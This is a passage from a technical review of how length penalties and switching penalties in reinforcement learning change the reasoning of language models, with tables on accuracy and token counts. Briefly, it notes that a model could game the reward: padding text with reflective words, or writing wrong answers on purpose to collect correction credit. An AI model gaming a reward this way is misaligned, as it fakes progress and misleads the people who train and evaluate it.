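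A length penalty could favour short attempts. Suppose a quick attempt takes 200 tokens and works 15% of the time, while a thorough one takes 1,000 tokens and works 40% of the time. If attempts are independent and the model recognises success, it needs an average of 1,333 tokens to succeed with quick attempts and 2,500 with thorough ones. With a large enough token budget, it eventually succeeds either way, so an outcome reward is nearly the same for both, but a length penalty favours quick attempts. If the model keeps this habit on harder problems, where quick attempts work only 4% of the time, it needs an average of 5,000 tokens.

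The experiment doesn't establish that this happened. The LCPO model's responses were 43% longer than those of the model with no penalty, so the penalty failed to shorten them. The O1-Pruner model's responses were only 1% shorter. Neither run shows what happens to segments when a length penalty shortens the traces substantially.

A few runaway responses could also explain the LCPO figures. Song and colleagues observed extremely long outputs from this model and capped outputs at 30,000 tokens. If one response in 18 reached that limit and the others resembled the unpenalised model's, the average would be about 4,985 tokens, close to the measured 5,009. The segment count would also match if the runaway responses contained a keyword about every 14 tokens, as a response stuck in a loop might. Most of the model's responses would then have no more segments than before.

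All four models started from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The counts rely on keywords, most of which probably don't mark switches. Song and colleagues also reported each method at its most accurate point in training, so the methods may have been compared at different stages. The O1-Pruner result is the better evidence of the two because its segment count nearly doubled while its average length hardly changed, but it comes from one model and apparently one run.

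### Counts from models whose traces did get shorter

Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that reflective words became rarer in a model whose traces shrank substantially. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 with several length rewards and counted seven words and phrases, including "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively", in its responses on AIME 2024. As the responses shortened, the frequency of these words per token fell under every method. It rose somewhat later in training, although the responses stayed short.

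They also had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, label reasoning behaviours in the traces of one of these models. Backtracking fell from over 30% of all labelled behaviours to just above 10%, while verification kept a stable share. The number of checks may still have fallen, because the average response at this setting shrank from 15,956 tokens to 5,263. If the number of behaviours fell in proportion, the model did about two-thirds less checking and about nine-tenths less backtracking.

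Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.9% to 31.5%, so most of the lost backtracking was probably not needed. Liu, Zhou and colleagues call it unnecessary, but they did not test whether the remaining switches abandoned better or worse approaches.

*Leash* (2025) reports a similar change under a length penalty whose strength adjusts during training. Use of expressions such as "recheck" and "re-evaluate", which mark re-checks rather than switches, fell from 9.38 to 3.62, then rose to 3.69. *Leash* interprets the rise as a sign that the model kept the checks it needed, but an increase of 0.07 is too small to show that.

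In *REA-RL*, Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025) measured how the effect varies with difficulty. They trained the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 with GRPO and a version of the Kimi length reward, then measured the average number of tokens between reflective words ("wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but"). The table's figure for reflective words per response is the average response length divided by that gap. Gaokao23 contains questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, and AMC23 comes from a US school competition easier than AIME.

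| Test set | Tokens per response | Gap between reflective words | Reflective words per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,344 → 420 | 105 → 814 | 12.7 → 0.5 | 91.7% → 86.0% |
| MATH500 | 3,893 → 2,197 | 108 → 128 | 36 → 17 | 92.0% → 88.4% |
| Gaokao23 | 3,785 → 2,115 | 91 → 115 | 42 → 18 | 81.8% → 72.2% |
| AMC23 | 5,840 → 3,834 | 103 → 120 | 57 → 32 | 88.1% → 87.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 10,460 → 8,050 | 85 → 99 | 123 → 81 | 48.3% → 50.0% |

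On GSM8K's primary-school problems, the model almost stopped reflecting. Deng and colleagues show a response with only 103 tokens of reasoning, in which the model makes a mistake and never checks it. On AIME, the model kept about two-thirds of its reflective words. They say this is because it needs reflection there to earn the accuracy reward.

However, the loss of reflective words doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy. Their number fell by roughly half on MATH500, Gaokao23 and AMC23, but accuracy fell by 3.6, 9.6 and 0.3 points respectively. The length reward must have removed other useful reasoning too, or made the reasoning less accurate in ways that a word count doesn't measure.

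These results differ from Song and colleagues' segment counts, perhaps because the starting models and keyword lists were different. The distilled versions of R1 already wrote many reflective words, so deleting those was an easy way to save tokens. Song and colleagues' model wrote far fewer segments to begin with. According to Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, the small distilled R1 models and QwQ are the most common starting points in research on shorter reasoning, so the drop in reflective words may be partly specific to those models.

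### Losing reasoning that a problem needs

A length penalty can also remove reasoning that the answer depends on. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty per token suits neither hard nor easy problems. Even a good solution to a hard problem is long, so the penalty discourages necessary reasoning. On an easy problem, the same penalty may be too small to remove padding. They call this the difficulty-penalty mismatch.

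They compared reinforcement learning without a length penalty, with a linear length penalty, and with their own method, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA). DDCA compares the lengths of correct responses only with one another, and multiplies the length penalty by the share of responses that are correct, so the penalty is smaller on hard problems. They tested two models of 1.5 billion parameters, the distilled R1 and DeepScaleR, which is the distilled R1 after further reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy and tokens per response.

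| Model and training | GSM8K | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, no length penalty | 85.1%, 1,921 | 25.0%, 11,202 |
| Distilled R1, linear penalty | 76.1%, 421 | 23.3%, 10,160 |
| Distilled R1, DDCA | 85.0%, 1,211 | 26.5%, 9,616 |
| DeepScaleR, no length penalty | 87.2%, 1,424 | 30.8%, 7,994 |
| DeepScaleR, linear penalty | 77.2%, 224 | 27.5%, 6,437 |
| DeepScaleR, DDCA | 86.9%, 672 | 29.8%, 6,109 |

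The linear penalty lowered accuracy most on the easy problems. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 9 to 10 points and responses became about 80% shorter, so the penalty was hardly too lenient there. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell by 1.7 and 3.3 points, but with 16 attempts at each of 30 problems, the standard error of such a difference is nearly 3 points.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain this. When all 16 responses to an easy problem are correct, the division magnifies their differences in length, however small the penalty per token, just as it can magnify GRSP's penalty when all are wrong. When only one response to a hard problem is correct, it gets the same advantage whatever its length. Under GRPO, a linear penalty on correct answers can therefore have the strongest effect on the easiest problems. DDCA doesn't divide the advantage by this standard deviation, which may be one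 reason why it did much less damage on GSM8K.

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues also blame wrong answers for lowering the baseline. For a group of *G* responses, of which *n* are correct with an average length *L̄*, the advantage of a correct response before dividing by the standard deviation is

$$A = \left(1 - \frac{n}{G}\right) - \gamma\left(L - \frac{n}{G}\bar{L}\right)$$

If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each with 6,000 tokens, each correct response is compared with a baseline of 1,500 tokens. With γ = 0.00005, its advantage is 0.525 instead of 0.75. GRPO then divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which raises it to 1.73, the same as without a length penalty. The lower baseline shifts every response in the group equally, so it doesn't change which correct response training prefers.

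Cut-offs give clearer evidence that accuracy can fall more on hard problems. When Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a limit of 4,096 tokens, its accuracy fell from 83.9% to 77.7% on MATH500 and from 28.9% to 19.2% on AIME 2024, relative drops of 7% and about a third. Before training, over 75% of its AIME responses were longer than 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH500. A cut-off could also discourage persistence directly, because a model that stays with a workable approach but runs out of tokens gets the same reward as if the approach had been useless.

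LASER adds a bonus of 0.5 to the reward for a correct response if the response stays below a target length, and otherwise leaves the reward unchanged. With a target of 8,192 tokens, the model scored 31.5% on AIME 2024 with 59% fewer tokens than before training. A version that sets separate targets for easy, medium and hard problems scored 34.2% with 64% fewer. This suggests that some long reasoning was unnecessary, even on hard problems.

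He and colleagues question the assumption that harder problems should always get more tokens. In the Qwen3 models, response length affected accuracy mainly on problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On these problems, accuracy was highest near the average length of a correct response and fell when responses were shorter or longer. On the hardest problems, accuracy stayed low at every length.

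### Length collapse and its opposite

Wang, Li and colleagues describe length collapse, in which responses shrink drastically while the reward keeps rising. They trained Llama3.1-8B, a conventional model from Meta, first on worked solutions and then with GRPO under different rewards. The table gives averages over five test sets and the results for MATH500.

| Reward | Average accuracy | Average tokens | MATH500 accuracy |
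|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 15.9% | 697.0 | 28.8% |
| With the Kimi length reward | 13.3% | 97.5 | 21.4% |
| With a cosine length reward | 9.5% | 9.1 | 10.0% |

The cosine reward varies with length along part of a cosine curve, with separate settings for right and wrong answers. The model trained with this reward stopped reasoning and wrote only an answer. It scored 25.8% on GPQA, about the same as guessing among four options. A nine-token response is too short to contain abandoned approaches, so counting switches alone would make it seem that the model no longer underthinks.

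Weak models may be especially prone to collapse. When every response to a problem is wrong, only the length reward differs between them. For wrong responses of 200, 400, 600 and 1,000 tokens, the Kimi formula gives 0, 0, 0 and −0.5. Training then makes the longest response less likely, and can do the same again in the next, shorter group. The models in this experiment already wrote only a few hundred tokens, so a collapse to nine tokens may be much less likely in a model that writes thousands. Deng and colleagues' GSM8K result looks like a milder case of collapse.

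Responses can also grow under a penalty meant to shorten them. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the reward *R* − *L*/*L*<sub>max</sub>, where *L*<sub>max</sub> is the maximum length. Responses first became shorter without losing accuracy, then grew again, mainly because wrong responses got longer. They suspect that the pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution, making its responses incoherent or degenerate. This penalty is severe, since a correct answer of maximum length gets no more reward than an empty wrong one. Song and colleagues' LCPO run may have failed in a similar way.

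### What switching penalties do to length

A switching penalty has no fixed effect on total length, because a model that switches less can use the saved tokens for longer thoughts. Under GRSP with Reinforce, the model produced fewer but longer segments, so total length hardly changed. If the reasoning in those segments also became deeper, the penalty did what a remedy for underthinking should do, and token savings would be a poor measure of its success.

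Song and colleagues also trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with and without GRSP. They report that GRSP shortened responses at every size with almost no change in accuracy. They also say the saving can grow with model size, though it was only 1% at 14 billion parameters.

TIP also left length almost unchanged. SteadyThought and NOWAIT saved many tokens, but both discourage re-checking as well, so fewer switches alone can't explain their savings.

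### Keeping the useful checks

Blocking "wait" removes checks the model may need, but many of its checks don't change the answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that the reflections of eight reasoning models on five mathematics test sets mostly confirmed the first answer instead of correcting it. Models trained on examples with more reflection did improve, mainly because their first answers were more often right.

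*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) suppresses the words that open reflections in which a model merely affirms what it has already written. This shortened responses by 8.4% to 18.7% in five models and sometimes improved accuracy. Responses shortened the most in the smallest model, the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1.

The rare corrections can still matter. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 80 of 100 problems and checking corrects 5 of the other 20. Then 95% of the checks change nothing, but removing the checks lowers accuracy from 85% to 80%. Wang, Feng and colleagues concluded from NOWAIT that explicit reflection is not essential for R1-style reasoning. But the smaller Qwen3 models lost accuracy on AIME with NOWAIT, which suggests that the conclusion holds only for some models.

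Deng and colleagues tried to protect reflection with a second reward:

$$R_{\text{reflect}} = \min\left(0,\; \frac{D}{D_{0.2}} - 1\right)$$

*D* is the number of reflective words per token, and *D*₀.₂ is its 20th percentile across the training responses. If *D*₀.₂ is one reflective word per 200 tokens, a response with one per 400 loses 0.5, and a response with one per 100 gains nothing. The reward therefore sets a minimum without rewarding more. It also doesn't reward padding, because extra text without reflective words lowers *D*.

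They combined it with a length reward that, unlike Kimi's, doesn't reward wrong answers for being short. They also built a "reflection model", which finds where a response first reaches the likely answer, cuts the rest of the reasoning and has the main model finish the response. Training then uses both the original and the shortened response, so the penalty falls mainly on text written after that point. The table gives averages over the five test sets.

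| Training | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 100% |
| GRPO with correctness only | 81.2% | 102% |
| With the Kimi length reward | 76.9% | 57% |
| Kimi length reward and reflection model | 79.5% | 52% |
| Revised length reward and reflection reward | 82.1% | 72% |
| All of the revised methods together | 80.7% | 64% |

With the reflection model, the length reward saved more tokens and lost less accuracy. This supports separating the two problems, since cutting text after the answer reduces overthinking without penalising the search before it. The reflection reward gave the highest accuracy, but part of that gain may come from the reward no longer favouring short wrong answers.

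Counting words is a weak way to protect checking, because a model can earn the reflection reward by writing "but" at regular intervals. The list of counted words also includes "alternatively", so the reward may protect premature switches along with useful checks. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) instead combines a length penalty with a reflection penalty that depends on the problem's complexity. Part of the motivation was the finding that wrong answers often contain excessive reflection, but this doesn't establish whether the reflection caused the errors.

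A model that scores the reasoning could distinguish useful checks from repetition, but this depends on the instructions behind its scores. Wang, Li and colleagues trained such a model to score conciseness and added its score to the reward only when the answer was correct. On Qwen2.5-7B, this method reached an average accuracy of 42.5%, compared with 39.3% for ordinary GRPO, and used 20% fewer tokens. But the prompt that produced the training scores lists "additional confirmation or verification" as grounds for a low score, with no exception for a check that finds an error.

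A more direct reward could give credit when a check turns a wrong intermediate answer into a right one, and nothing for repeated confirmation. It would need a safeguard, because a model could earn the credit by writing a wrong answer first and then correcting it. Giving every response with a correct final answer the same total credit, however many corrections it contains, would remove that incentive. But, as with the original outcome reward, it would then be unclear which steps helped.
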